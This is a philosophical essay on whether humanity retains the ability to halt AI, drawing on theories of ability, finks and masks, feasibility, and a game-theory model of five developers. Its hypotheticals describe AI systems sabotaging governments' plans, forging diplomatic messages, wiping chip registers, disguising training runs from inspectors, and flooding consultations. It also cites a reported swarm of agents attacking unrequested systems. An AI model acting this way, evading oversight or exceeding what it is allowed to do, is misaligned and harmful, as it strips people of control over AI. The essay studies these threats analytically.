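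The effects that Kulveit and Sahoo fear don't clearly belong on either part of the ladder. People whose news and advice came from AI might be calm and reason well from what they had been told, but they wouldn't be like Bill, who knows where the rubbish should go. Estlund's test doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns what would happen if people tried and kept trying, and these people might never see a reason to start. Like the original conditional, it assumes that they have got past the point at which AI stopped them.

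Kadri Vihvelin defends the conditional analysis differently, using Susan Wolf's example of a woman whose attacker frightens her so badly that she can't consider screaming. Vihvelin says the woman is able to scream, since she knows how to and doesn't have laryngitis, and that she lacks only the ability to bring herself to scream.

Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, argue that this depends on what "bring herself to" means. If it means acting on a choice she reached by deliberating, Vihvelin may be right, because the woman might still scream spontaneously. But then the conditional analysis has to be about deliberate choices, and it fails in other cases. If a friend throws a cricket ball at you as you come through her front door, you may be able to catch it, but if you stopped to deliberate, it would hit a vase before you had decided. If "bring herself to"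 instead means making any choice at all, the woman has no way left to scream intentionally, and it is hard to see how she is still able to.

Southwood and Gilabert's distinction helps here, though they were not discussing AI. People sometimes scream or catch a ball without deliberating, but a worldwide halt to AI training would require someone to draft rules and governments to debate and agree on them. A war or a financial crash might also end training, but that wouldn't be humanity exercising an ability. So if AI made people unable to deliberate their way to a halt, they would have no other way of choosing one. This is a good reason to think they would have lost the ability, though some philosophers reply that it would only be masked.

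### Whether the scenario needs misaligned AI

All this matters less if AI is unlikely to put the choice out of reach. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario in that paper either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what the people in charge of it want, or end with a small group of humans in power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people run them. If their AI were aligned, they could ask truthful, extremely intelligent assistants where things were heading. They would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and they would be few enough to strike a deal.

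In the notes, the author is also more hopeful about culture, because people whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing. The author guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

In the comments, Jan Kulveit replied that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, while "culture is largely what sets the preferences". Kulveit gave the example of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people in India and Pakistan whose anonymous accounts have influenced his views. The author answered that humans would still own the AI systems that produced the culture.

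The author's attempt to defend the scenario without misalignment is more troubling. Companies might be able to build truthful AI but not sell it, because customers prefer to be flattered and honest answers make the companies look bad. Then no AI would warn anyone as the danger approached. The author found this more convincing than expected, but still doubted that market pressure against truthful AI would be strong enough to suppress every warning. That doubt seems reasonable if people keep using several competing AI systems, but less so if they all rely on two or three.

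David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did as its operators wished. Duvenaud expects voters to fear for their jobs and elect politicians who promise to keep humans in charge. Competition would leave those politicians with no workable way to slow automation, so they would break the promise, and voters would try someone else at the next election. In that scenario voters can still choose to change course, and repeatedly do, but their choice has no effect.

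## The view that the ability remains but is blocked

If AI stopped people from halting its development, they might have lost the ability to halt it, or they might still have the ability but be blocked from exercising it. The new dispositionalism, a theory developed by the philosophers Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, often supports the second description. They argue that abilities are a kind of disposition, so people can keep an ability while something prevents them from exercising it, just as a glass stays fragile when packing keeps it from breaking.

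The view began from a parallel between abilities and dispositions. Vetter explains in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that the standard objections to the conditional analysis of ability have counterparts for dispositions, such as a wire's being live or a glass's being fragile. If a gust of wind carries the golfer's ball away from the hole, the wind is a mask. Lehrer, who would gain the ability to take a red sweet by choosing one, is like Martin's dead wire, which would become live if a conductor touched it. Most people conclude from the wire that the simple conditional describes dispositions badly, not that dispositions don't exist. So the new dispositionalists replaced "would do it if she tried" with "is disposed to do it when she tries", and left the problem of finks and masks to the theory of dispositions.

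Fara, Vihvelin and Smith differ in the details of this view. Fara says that someone is able to do a thing in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do it when she tries in those circumstances. Vihvelin allows an ability to be a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to form intentions and to reason about what to do. In *Rational Capacities*, Smith wanted to distinguish people who are responsible for failing to exercise a capacity they have from people who lack it.

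All three were mainly trying to show that free will can exist even if determinism is true. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) explains the idea by comparison with a lump of sugar, which is soluble even if earlier causes have settled that it will stay dry. By the same reasoning, humanity could be able to halt AI even if earlier causes had settled that it wouldn't.

### Lewis's repair

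The theory needs an account of dispositions that can handle finks, and Vihvelin adopted the one Lewis gave in *Finkish Dispositions*. When a glass is struck and breaks, the blow and some property of the glass, perhaps the way its molecules hold together, jointly cause the breaking. Lewis calls this property the causal basis of the glass's fragility. A causal basis must belong to the thing that has the disposition. In one of Lewis's examples, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible is the brother's.

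The sorcerer's glass would lose its basis if someone struck it. But if someone struck it and it kept the basis long enough for the blow to take effect, it would break. That situation is more remote than one in which someone merely strikes the glass, because the sorcerer's spell has to fail, but we can still consider it.

This isn't quite enough. A second, malicious sorcerer could be ready to make a sturdy green glass fragile on impact. If the glass were struck and stayed green, it would break, so its colour would wrongly count as a basis for its fragility. Lewis therefore requires the blow and the basis together to cause the breaking. He also requires the basis to include everything the glass itself needs to contribute. Otherwise, a glass that had half a basis and would acquire the other half on impact would already count as fragile.

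On Lewis's account, a thing is disposed to respond to a trigger in a certain way if and only if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the trigger, would cause the response if the trigger occurred and the thing kept the property for long enough. Nothing more would be needed from the thing itself. Lewis rejected the simpler option of holding all the thing's intrinsic properties fixed, because a glass that kept all of them through a blow couldn't bend, vibrate or crack, and so wouldn't break.

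Lewis's test gives a sensible result for the revolt that strips regulators of their powers. If they kept those powers for long enough, training would stop, so they had the ability to stop it until the decision.

The test fails for masks. The packed cup doesn't break however long it keeps its basis, because the packing never affected the basis. Likewise, regulators whose orders the courts always suspend still have their powers, but training continues anyway. Lewis answered by describing the trigger more carefully. He said a poison is disposed to kill "if ingested without its antidote", and he suspected that the dispute about masks was only over styles of book-keeping. Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of ways to defend Lewis's analysis against masks and mimics and concluded that none works.

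Vihvelin's later version, from 2013, is limited to test cases, which contain no masks or mimics, and depends on whether the response would follow in a suitable proportion of them. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, objects that we can't recognise a test case without already knowing which disposition we are testing for. Clarke also thinks that holding properties fixed makes the analysis attribute too many dispositions. If someone dropped a soft-boiled egg and it kept its mass and shape, it would bounce, so the analysis seems to imply that soft-boiled eggs are disposed to bounce.

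The egg example shows a risk in applying Lewis's test to politics. A coalition of governments might be able to halt training for as long as it stayed united. But if it would split at the first sign of lost profits, holding its unity fixed would be like holding the egg's shape fixed. We would mistake a weak coalition for a strong one whose ability a fink would remove.

Fara's account of dispositions allows for masks. He takes a disposition to concern what a thing generally does because of its own nature, and a general truth can have exceptions. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, quotes Fara's remark that wood is disposed to burn when heated, although it doesn't burn in a vacuum chamber.

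### The intervener who never has to act

The new dispositionalists usually test their view on a story by Harry Frankfurt from 1969. Jones means to kill the mayor. A scientist named Black wants him to do it and has put a device in his brain that will force him to go ahead if he wavers. Jones doesn't waver, so he kills the mayor for his own reasons and the device does nothing. Frankfurt thought that Jones was responsible for the killing even though he couldn't have done otherwise. He concluded that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

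Fara and Smith reply that Jones could have done otherwise. For Fara, Black is a mask in waiting. Jones is disposed to hold back when he tries to, and Black's presence would stop that disposition from showing itself without taking it away. Smith calls Black a standby cause, one that has no effects in the circumstances. To find out what Jones is able to do, we should leave Black out and consider Jones's brain. (Vihvelin prefers to call Black a fink. It depends on whether the device would destroy Jones's disposition or only block it.)

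None of them was writing about AI, but an AI system could play Black's part. Suppose one system drafts documents and keeps records for most of the world's governments, and works perfectly as long as nobody tries to restrain AI. If ministers began to plan a halt, it would sabotage the plan. They never begin, because they like the results. On Smith's view these governments can still halt AI, since the system isn't interfering with them.

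Years of faultless service would be no evidence that such a system was harmless. To find out by experience, someone would have to start restraining it or stage a convincing rehearsal. If Frankfurt is right, the ministers would be responsible for carrying on because they did so for their own reasons. People who say the AI race is a human choice could therefore be right even if humans could no longer redirect AI.

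Cohen and Handfield (2007), in *Finking Frankfurt*, accept Smith's verdict about interveners who are separate from the agent but argue that it fails for another of Frankfurt's characters, the willing addict. She is so dependent on a drug that she would take it whatever she decided. She always takes it gladly, before the craving starts, so she may not know she is addicted. Smith would have to say that her addiction masks her ability to abstain.

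Cohen and Handfield use a test from Sungho Choi, which asks whether an exact duplicate of the thing would obviously have the disposition. A duplicate of the sorcerer's glass, with no sorcerer around, is obviously fragile. A duplicate of the addict is just as addicted as she is. They conclude that addiction has removed her ability to abstain. (Lewis would have disagreed, since he thought that one thing could be disposed both to break and not to break.)

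A society could resemble the willing addict if it let AI run its hospitals, payrolls and power grids, happily extended the arrangement every year, and never discovered that it couldn't have stopped. If the dependence had become part of how the society worked, Cohen and Handfield's reasoning would imply that the ability to stop was gone. A hostile AI system in a distant data centre would be more like Black.

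### Four ways to block a halt

A halt takes two steps, choosing to halt and carrying out that choice, and finks and masks can act at either. In the first step, the trigger is a good reason to change course and the manifestation is a decision. That decision then triggers the second step. The four cases below are invented.

| | Choosing step | Carrying-out step |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | AI-written objections flood every consultation on a halt, so the legislature never gets to a vote, although its members could still weigh the case | AI systems disguise training runs as ordinary computing, so inspectors with full powers find nothing to shut down |
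| Fink | When governments begin to negotiate a halt, an AI system sends them forged messages from one another and destroys the trust they needed to agree | When the order goes out, an AI system wipes the register of chips and cancels the inspectors' appointments, so nobody is left to enforce it |

The remedy depends on whether the ability is masked or a fink has removed it. If it is masked, people can remove the mask. For example, the legislature could limit machine-written submissions, and the inspectors could look for disguised training runs in data centres' electricity bills. If a fink has removed the ability, people have to rebuild what was lost, and trust between governments may take years to recover. Confusing the two would waste money, for example on hiring more inspectors who still couldn't find the training runs.

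A fink that hasn't yet acted is dangerous in a different way, because trying to use the ability destroys it. If an attempt fails because of a mask, people may be roughly where they were and can try again once they have found the obstacle, whereas a fink leaves them worse off than if they had waited. The government in the last cell of the table should therefore make a paper copy of the register before it gives the order.

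But people must also be able to remove a mask, which may be no easier than halting the AI systems, especially if those same systems are guarding the mask.

### Whether the remaining ability is the one that matters

Whittle's main objection begins with Ben, an excellent swimmer who has been tied to a chair and watches a child drown in a lake. Ben can swim in one sense, but that has no bearing on whether he is to blame.

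Whittle calls general abilities global and specific ones local, and adds that an ability is more local the more circumstances we hold fixed. Ben has the global ability to swim but lacks the local ability to swim while tied to a chair. Jones likewise keeps a global ability to hold back, but lacks the local ability to hold back with Black's device in his head. Whittle thinks that questions about responsibility are naturally about local abilities. The claim that humans could still redirect AI is also about a local ability.

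Smith can reply that the ropes are holding Ben, whereas the device isn't doing anything to Jones. Whittle answers with an oven whose "on" switch makes it destroy itself. Nobody ever switches it on, so the mechanism never acts, but the oven still can't heat food. The governments with the AI saboteur are in the same position as the oven's owner, because they appear to have a means of redirecting the AI that would fail if they tried to use it.

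In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Yishai Cohen argues against Vihvelin using the reverse case, in which an intervener gives an agent an ability rather than taking one away. Suppose an international agency stood ready to send trained inspectors to any government that ordered a halt. It would be natural to say that those governments were more able to halt training today, even before the agency had sent anyone. If help on standby can increase an ability, then sabotage on standby can presumably reduce one.

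A mask can also become permanent. In another of Whittle's cases, Black enjoys controlling Jones so much that he leaves the device in and programs it with every decision he wants Jones to make. By coincidence, Jones always decides as Black wishes. Whittle points out that, on Fara's own principles, the device now removes Jones's ability rather than masking it, because it has become part of his normal circumstances. Fara had similarly said that a barrel nailed to a restaurant floor is no longer disposed to roll, because being nailed down is now "a way of life" for it. An AI system that could sabotage a halt from inside a few ministries might count as a mask, but it might no longer count as one after being part of every ministry for a generation. The theory doesn't specify when that change would happen.

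Local ability can also exist without global ability. Whittle imagines failing at a five-foot jump in almost all circumstances but reliably clearing it in one fortunate set. Humanity might similarly be bad at restraining profitable technologies in general but able to halt AI training while so few companies can make the chips. In that case, the present supply chain would matter more than the record of past bans.

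Pruss (2013), in *The dispositional account of ability, the Principle of Alternate Possibility and compatibilism*, argues that Fara has no principled way to decide how much of the situation to include in the ability. If the circumstances are just "deciding whether to stay or run", then a man who doesn't know he is tied down counts as able to run. If they include a neurosurgeon waiting to intervene, then Jones no longer counts as able to hold back.

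Kittle, in *Abilities to do otherwise*, suggests that there needn't be one right level of detail for specifying an ability. Suppose a woman taking her frail father out for coffee asks her brother whether their father can still walk. She wants to know whether he can manage fifty metres on the flat. Her brother, who has a steep driveway, might use the same words to ask whether their father can get up it. Both are asking about abilities that the father really has or lacks. The question "Could humanity halt AI?" is incomplete in the same way until somebody specifies how quickly, and whether governments would have to do it with the AI systems they now depend on.

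Vihvelin replies to the case of Ben, as Clarke explains, by separating a narrow ability, which is having what it takes to do something, from a wide ability, which also requires favorable surroundings. A guitarist whose guitar is locked in a cupboard, or guarded by a bully ready to tackle anyone who reaches for it, has the narrow ability to play but not the wide one. Governments with a saboteur in their computers would also have only a narrow ability to halt AI.

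Clarke asks whether even a wide ability is enough. Someone might have the skill, a guitar and no bully to stop her, yet whether she plays might still not be up to her. Clarke raises this on behalf of people who think determinism threatens free will, but the problem can arise here without determinism. Governments might have the expertise, the legal powers and nothing preventing a halt, while AI advisers settled whether they ever ordered one, and a list of what the governments had wouldn't reveal this.

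### The coma patient returns

Vetter and Jaster argue that the new dispositionalism handles masks well but fails on the same kind of example as the conditional analysis. In one such example, Betty is in a coma. If she tried to raise her arm, she would raise it, because she would only try if she had woken up. This leaves the question of whether she is disposed to raise it when she tries, even though she is in a coma.

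Fara says that a thing can't have a disposition if the trigger can't happen to it. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall isn't disposed to bounce when dropped. But bounciness seems to depend on the rubber, so it would be strange if a nail could take it away.

Vihvelin answers that Betty is able to raise her arm in one sense and unable in another. If the coma has left her motor system intact, she still has the disposition that leads from trying to moving. She may lack other dispositions in the bundle, those that lead from reasons to a choice. Vetter and Jaster reply that the coma might spare those too, and only leave them with nothing to operate on. If Betty had no thoughts at all, but every mechanism that would take her from one thought to the next were intact, she would have all the dispositions she needs to add 279 and 315 in her head. There is still a very good sense in which she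 couldn't do it, because an agent with an ability must be able to start exercising it, and someone can have a disposition that is never triggered.

A parliament could be in Betty's condition if its rules were in order and its members would pass any sensible bill, but nobody had the authority to summon it. AI might put a whole society in a similar condition, with its institutions undamaged, if people came to rely on assistants that never raised the question of a halt. The ability would then be only masked, in Vihvelin's first sense, but saying so would help nobody. This objection seems decisive for the choosing step. The new dispositionalism does better at the carrying-out step, where people have already made a decision and the question is what stands in its way.

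### Ability as a matter of degree

Vetter and Jaster's other main objection is that we ascribe a disposition only if it shows itself fairly regularly when its trigger occurs, whereas a rare success can be enough for an ability. Usain Bolt, for example, had the ability to run 100 metres in record time, although he almost always failed when he tried. How often someone must succeed varies with the ability.

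Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, argues that to have an ability is to succeed in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations. A better pianist succeeds in more of them. General and specific abilities differ in which situations are relevant, so both can come in degrees.

Invented figures can illustrate how this changes the dispute about masks. Suppose governments decide on a halt in a hundred possible situations, which differ in who holds office, how the economy is doing and so on. The decision succeeds in 80% of the situations without an AI saboteur and in 40% of those with one. If ten of the hundred include a saboteur, training stops in 76. If our own situation includes one and we hold that fixed, the rate is 40%. The general ability is then largely intact, but the specific ability is half what it would be without the saboteur. If such systems spread to every government,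 the general figure would also fall towards 40%. This gradual decline describes the nailed-down barrel better than an account that has to name the day on which the barrel lost its disposition to roll.

Like the conditional, counting only the situations in which governments decide on a halt leaves out the step of choosing one. Jaster's book adds an "existential requirement" for people who can't form the intention at all. For the redirection claim, it would be more informative to take the situations in which there are good reasons for a halt and count those in which training stops.

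Clarke notes, about an earlier theory of this type, that there may be uncountably many relevant situations on each side, so it isn't clear what a proportion of them would be. Jaster's book discusses this problem. In practice, nobody can survey even a hundred possible worlds, so any figure would have to come from rehearsals, smaller bans and guesswork.

The proportion needed depends on how the claim is used. Krueger wants people to use the power he says they still have, and even a modest chance of success is enough for that purpose. A government that keeps training larger models on the grounds that it could always stop later needs a much better chance of success.

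## The view that there is no one to make the choice

In Lehrer's example of the red sweets, the choice belongs to a single person. Humanity has no meetings or elections, and nobody has the authority to speak for it. So one can object that the claim "AI's course would change if humanity chose to change it" is incomplete rather than false, because nobody has said what would count as humanity choosing.

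The objection also challenges the claim that humanity "could" redirect AI, because if humanity isn't an agent, it has no abilities, just as a glass has none. Krueger comes close to conceding the objection in *AI is not inevitable*, which describes a world where countries can't cooperate and "there's no one in charge" but then argues that people still have power.

### What "humanity chose" might mean

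Perhaps humanity chooses a halt when everyone wants one. Opinion is already moving that way in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026, which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Thinking that AI is developing too fast isn't the same as wanting a halt, but suppose that everybody on earth did want one. Training might still continue, even though "everybody" includes the people who would have to stop it. Similarly, when everyone in a stadium is standing, they might all prefer that everyone sat down, yet each stays standing because anyone who sat down alone would see nothing. So if choosing means wanting, the redirection claim could be false even with unanimous support for a halt.

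Or perhaps humanity chooses a halt when enough key actors each decide on one. The claim is then almost certainly true but almost trivial, because if every company and government able to train the most capable models decided to stop, and did, nobody would be left to train them. Similarly, the roads of Paris would be empty tomorrow if every motorist decided to stay at home, but no single motorist can empty them.

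Humanity might instead choose through an institution with authority over everyone concerned, as a country does when its parliament passes a law. On this reading there is a real chooser, but no institution has that authority over AI. The United Nations Security Council perhaps comes closest. It can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto its decisions. In the nearest situation where a world authority orders a halt, somebody has already created that authority. The redirection claim would then mean that humanity could create an institution that could halt AI, which is much less reassuring.

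The worry is that "humans could still redirect AI" can be read in two ways. It is obviously true if it means that AI would be redirected if every key actor decided to stop, but it is encouraging only if it also means that someone can bring those decisions about.

### Five developers

Suppose only five developers can train the most capable models, and each will halt only if the other four do. All five are training now.

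The race would stop if all five developers halted. But if only the most cautious one halts, each of the others still sees three rivals training and carries on. The same happens if two or three halt, and the last developer will halt only after the other four have. No developer can therefore stop the race by deciding to, though any of them can prevent a general halt by refusing to join it. So none of the five has power over whether the race stops, according to Goldman's test.

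They needn't be reckless or hypocritical to end up like this. The invented figures below give the value of each outcome to a developer.

| | The other four all halt | At least one other keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| It halts | 10 | 0 |
| It keeps training | 7 | 4 |

Every developer prefers a general halt, worth 10, to the race, worth 4. But a developer that halts while a rival keeps training gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that all four others will halt, halting is worth 10*p* on average and training is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Halting is better only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

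That is harder to satisfy than it may sound, because all four rivals have to halt. If a developer is 80% sure that each rival will halt, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is only 41%, so it keeps training. It would have to be about 87% sure of each before it stopped. Five developers who all want a halt, and who trust one another fairly well, can therefore keep racing indefinitely.

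Suppose there is an agreement that takes effect only when all five developers have signed, with inspectors in the data centres who would report at once if anyone resumed training. Signing is no longer a gamble, because if one developer refuses, the agreement never takes effect and the others carry on as before. Once four have signed, the fifth can stop the race by signing. The developers want the same things as before, but each can now act on "I will if you will", whereas previously it could only halt and hope the others did too. The agreement also gives "if they chose to" a clear meaning, because they choose by signing.

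The example favors the redirection claim in one respect, because a developer that found its rivals had halted would prefer to halt too. If we change the 7 to 12, each developer would most like to race alone, and so would be tempted to sign the agreement and then cheat. (Game theorists call the original version an assurance game and this one a prisoner's dilemma.) Inspection could still sustain the agreement. Suppose cheating is worth 12 until the inspectors discover it and 4 afterwards, when the others resume racing. Cheating is then the better choice only if it goes undiscovered for more than three-quarters of the time.

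This assumes that a short lead is worth little. If a few months of secret training could put one developer permanently ahead, discovering it afterwards would not help, and the agreement would need a way to prevent cheating as well as detect it. So verification is enough if the developers mainly fear being left behind, but they also need enforcement if each hopes to win.

josefely applies the same kind of reasoning to the United States and China, explaining why a slowdown by one side alone doesn't work and what methods each could use to check on the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that constraints on developing and deploying the most advanced AI can be ones that outsiders verify and audit. If they are right, an agreement like the one in the example is at least something that governments could write.

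### Drawing a red card

The five developers might also halt without an agreement, if all of them happened to lose their nerve in the same week. But little follows from that possibility, as Anthony Kenny's 1975 example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows. Someone with a pack of face-down cards can pick out a card that is either red or black whenever you ask, but she can't pick out a red one on request, nor a black one.

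Kenny argued that ability isn't any kind of possibility. If it were, someone would be able to pick a card that is red or black only if there were a possible situation, of some suitable kind, in which she picks one. The card has only one colour, so in that situation she either picks a red card or picks a black one. She would therefore be able to pick a red card or able to pick a black one. But a person can be able to pick a red-or-black card without having either of those abilities.

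Mark Brown later tried to rescue the view by using sets of possible situations instead of single ones. Roughly, someone is able to produce a result if they have an option that leads to it however things turn out. On this account, someone drawing from face-down cards is able to draw a card that is red or black, but not able to draw a red one, because no way of drawing guarantees it.

In Kenny's example, a person might draw a red card from a pack without being able to draw red at will. Similarly, humanity might or might not halt AI, but the redirection claim is more like saying that humanity can draw red at will. A halt would break no law of nature and need no new invention, but this shows only that a halt is possible.

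The conditional analysis gives the right answer about the cards. If she tried to pick a red card, she might well pick a black one, so it isn't true that she would succeed. But the analysis can give this answer only because there is someone who can try. Before the agreement, each of the five developers could try to do its own part in a halt, but none had any way of trying to bring about the whole halt. The agreement in effect gives them that ability, as turning the cards face up would give her the ability to pick a red one.

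### Whether a crowd can have an ability

Political philosophers discuss the same problem under the name "feasibility". Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), say that a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if it is "one we could actually bring about", so whether it is feasible depends largely on who "we" are.

Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2007 that a result is feasible for an agent or a set of agents when they would be reasonably likely to achieve it if they tried. Stemplowska's *Feasibility* (2016), which covers both individuals and collectives, is one of the works that refined this approach. But in *The feasibility issue*, Southwood now doubts that any existing account can deal with groups that aren't agents, which are common in politics.

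If talk of ability presupposes an agent, then "humanity can halt AI" is either false or neither true nor false, much like a statement about the present king of France. Southwood points out that we would then have to throw out much of ordinary political thinking. One could instead translate claims about the group into claims about what its members can do, an approach Southwood associates with Holly Lawford-Smith. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) asks how to find out what a collective is able to do, and how its obligations pass to its members. Southwood objects to the translation because every member may be able to do their part even though the members can't work together. The five developers were in that position.

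Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, argues that it is both mistaken and unhelpful to say that uncoordinated groups have obligations. It is unhelpful because so many people face the question of what morality requires of them when they could do some good with others but not alone. One could make the same complaint about the claim that humans could still redirect AI, since an engineer who hears that humanity could stop AI still doesn't know what to do.

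But unorganised groups do sometimes seem to have abilities. Suppose a car has pinned a cyclist to the road, and four strangers are standing nearby. None of them could lift the car alone, and they have no procedure for making decisions. If they did nothing, nobody would accept the excuse that no group had existed to lift the car. They could have lifted it together, each taking a corner, and a shout from one of them would have been enough to coordinate them. Several philosophers, including Felix Pinkert (2014), credit unorganised groups with abilities as well as obligations. Southwood similarly observes that many of the most important questions in politics depend on whether a disunited collection of people could become something more unified.

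The strangers seem able to lift the car even before they organise, because they can organise themselves using abilities they already have, such as shouting and taking hold of a bumper. Similarly, a pianist who has to open the lid first can still play the piano. One might object that the strangers are like Martin's dead wire, and gain the ability to lift the car only when they organise. But the wire differs from the strangers because it needs a machine to make it live.

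So humanity's lack of a decision procedure doesn't refute the redirection claim, provided that people could create one. How able they are to do so depends largely on how long it would take. Southwood notes that feasibility seems to come in degrees, and that it would be more feasible for Australia to close its offshore centres for asylum seekers this year than this week. The strangers need a few seconds, but rival governments might need years to agree on inspections and build the means to carry them out. If that took ten years and superintelligence arrived in five, humanity could organise a halt, but too late for it to matter.

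Southwood also raises the possibility that a country could end up with an institution that nobody is able to establish. Democracy in Equatorial Guinea, for instance, might realistically come about only through gradual evolution. Controls on AI could similarly develop from technical standards and telephone hotlines without anyone having planned them. That would be good news for people who want AI's course to change, but it wouldn't make the redirection claim true, because the claim is about what would happen if humanity chose to redirect AI.

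### Amodei's argument against stopping

The dispute about AI is partly about whether governments and companies are more like the four strangers or like the five developers before their agreement. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei did not include stopping AI among the remedies, and called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

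In this argument, the five developers' problem arises at two levels. If one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. Amodei could see no way to persuade those countries to stop, because AI is so valuable to them and a halt would be so hard to enforce. The most that seemed realistic to him was to deny them chips for a few years, which would give the democracies a lead they could use to be more careful.

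None of this conflicts with "if everyone halted, the race would stop". Amodei's point was that nobody can get everyone to halt. Yet the same essay ends by expressing faith that humanity can pass the test that AI sets it, depending on "our character and our determination as a species". Humanity seems to be an agent when it has a test to pass but not when it has a technology to stop. (Amodei could reply that millions of people working separately might pass the test, while a halt needs them to act together.)

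Krueger thinks agreement is achievable, and that there might even be more political will to stop superintelligence than there was to stop nuclear weapons, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. He asks how the United States would have reacted if North Korea had been trying to build the world's first nuclear weapon rather than its own first. This is a good argument that a halt is possible, but an odd one for agreement, since it imagines one powerful country stopping another. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that "Humanity must choose" and that limits would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think".

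Amodei has since moved part of the way towards them. In June, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments the power to block the release of dangerous models. It also called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the benefits of AI among its members and withhold chips from adversaries. Other countries would have increasing reason to join, and ideally the whole world would. In terms of the five developers, this plan is meant to change the figures in the table by making it more valuable to be inside an agreement and less valuable to be outside.

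In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI more slowly. Under the plan, independent evaluators would first work inside each company with the access of an employee, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Amodei describes this as the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. Companies in democracies would then coordinate with one another, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Sam Altman, whom Lovely had been arguing against, agreed that development needs to slow down.

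The change of mind is only about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws in November that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement, but he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's reasons in September were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. These are reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't show that rivals have become easier to persuade, which was the difficulty in January. Perhaps Amodei was too pessimistic then, or perhaps the slowdown now seems worth attempting even if it is unlikely to succeed. This slowdown may also be smaller than the one the January essay ruled out, since Amodei says progress will still seem fast.

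Being infeasible is also different from being undesirable, and only infeasibility counts against the redirection claim. Southwood rejects the view that a thing is infeasible whenever its drawbacks are too great, and cites work with Matthew Lindauer on how people use the word. People are reluctant to call things with serious drawbacks feasible, but the reluctance can disappear once someone spells out the drawbacks. In the November passage, Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Those are mostly reasons not to want a halt. The case that a halt is infeasible still rests on the January argument about enforcement.

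Amodei's opinion on this also differs from a weather forecast in that it can affect the outcome, because Anthropic is one of the developers whose decisions are in question. In the example, each developer halts only if it is confident enough that the other four will. Every chief executive who announces that stopping is impossible gives the others a reason to be less confident. An offer to halt if all the others verifiably did would give them a reason to be more confident, and the developer making it would lose little if they refused. Amodei writes in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but its rivals have no way to check what Anthropic believes.

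## Whether AI-shaped preferences are an obstacle or a change of mind

Even if governments found a way to decide on a halt together, people might no longer want one by then, because AI had changed what they want. Suppose a country holds a referendum on joining a worldwide halt to AI training. A year earlier 60% of voters were in favour, but now 60% vote against. The result alone doesn't show why their preferences changed. If they had learned something in the meantime, the country still has the ability to choose a halt and has used it to say no. If AI systems had manipulated them, one might say instead that the manipulation blocked or destroyed that ability.

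### Plum and the neuroscientists

Philosophers have a standard example of someone whose desires other people have shaped. Derk Pereboom uses four versions of it to argue that people aren't morally responsible for actions that earlier causes determine. In each version, a man called Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons.

In the first version, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by something like radio. Just before he starts to think about killing White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, which inevitably leads him to decide to kill White. He would have spared White otherwise. The decision still fits his character, because he is often selfish anyway and approves of the desires he acts on. In the second version, neuroscientists programmed Plum at birth so that he would often reason egoistically. In the third, he grew up in a community that encouraged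 such reasoning. In the fourth, nobody did anything unusual to him, but earlier causes still determined what he would do.

Pereboom expects us to agree that the first Plum isn't responsible. No step from one version to the next seems to make a relevant difference, so the fourth Plum isn't responsible either. According to Pereboom, all of them are excused because causes beyond their control determined their actions.

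In *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, Turyn (2026) rejects the step from the first version to the second, arguing that the button masks Plum's ability to choose for reasons and that we often excuse people because of a mask. If somebody pushes Anne and she treads on Ben's foot, Ben will stop blaming her once he finds out about the push, because it interfered with her control over her movements. If somebody handcuffs a paramedic to a streetlight, we don't blame the paramedic for failing to save a patient.

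Some masks don't excuse people from blame. Frankfurt's device doesn't excuse Jones, because it never has to act, so Turyn requires the mask to have actually interfered. A paramedic is also still to blame if he handcuffed himself because he wanted the patient to die and feared that his instinct to help would take over. Turyn therefore adds that the person must not be responsible for the mask.

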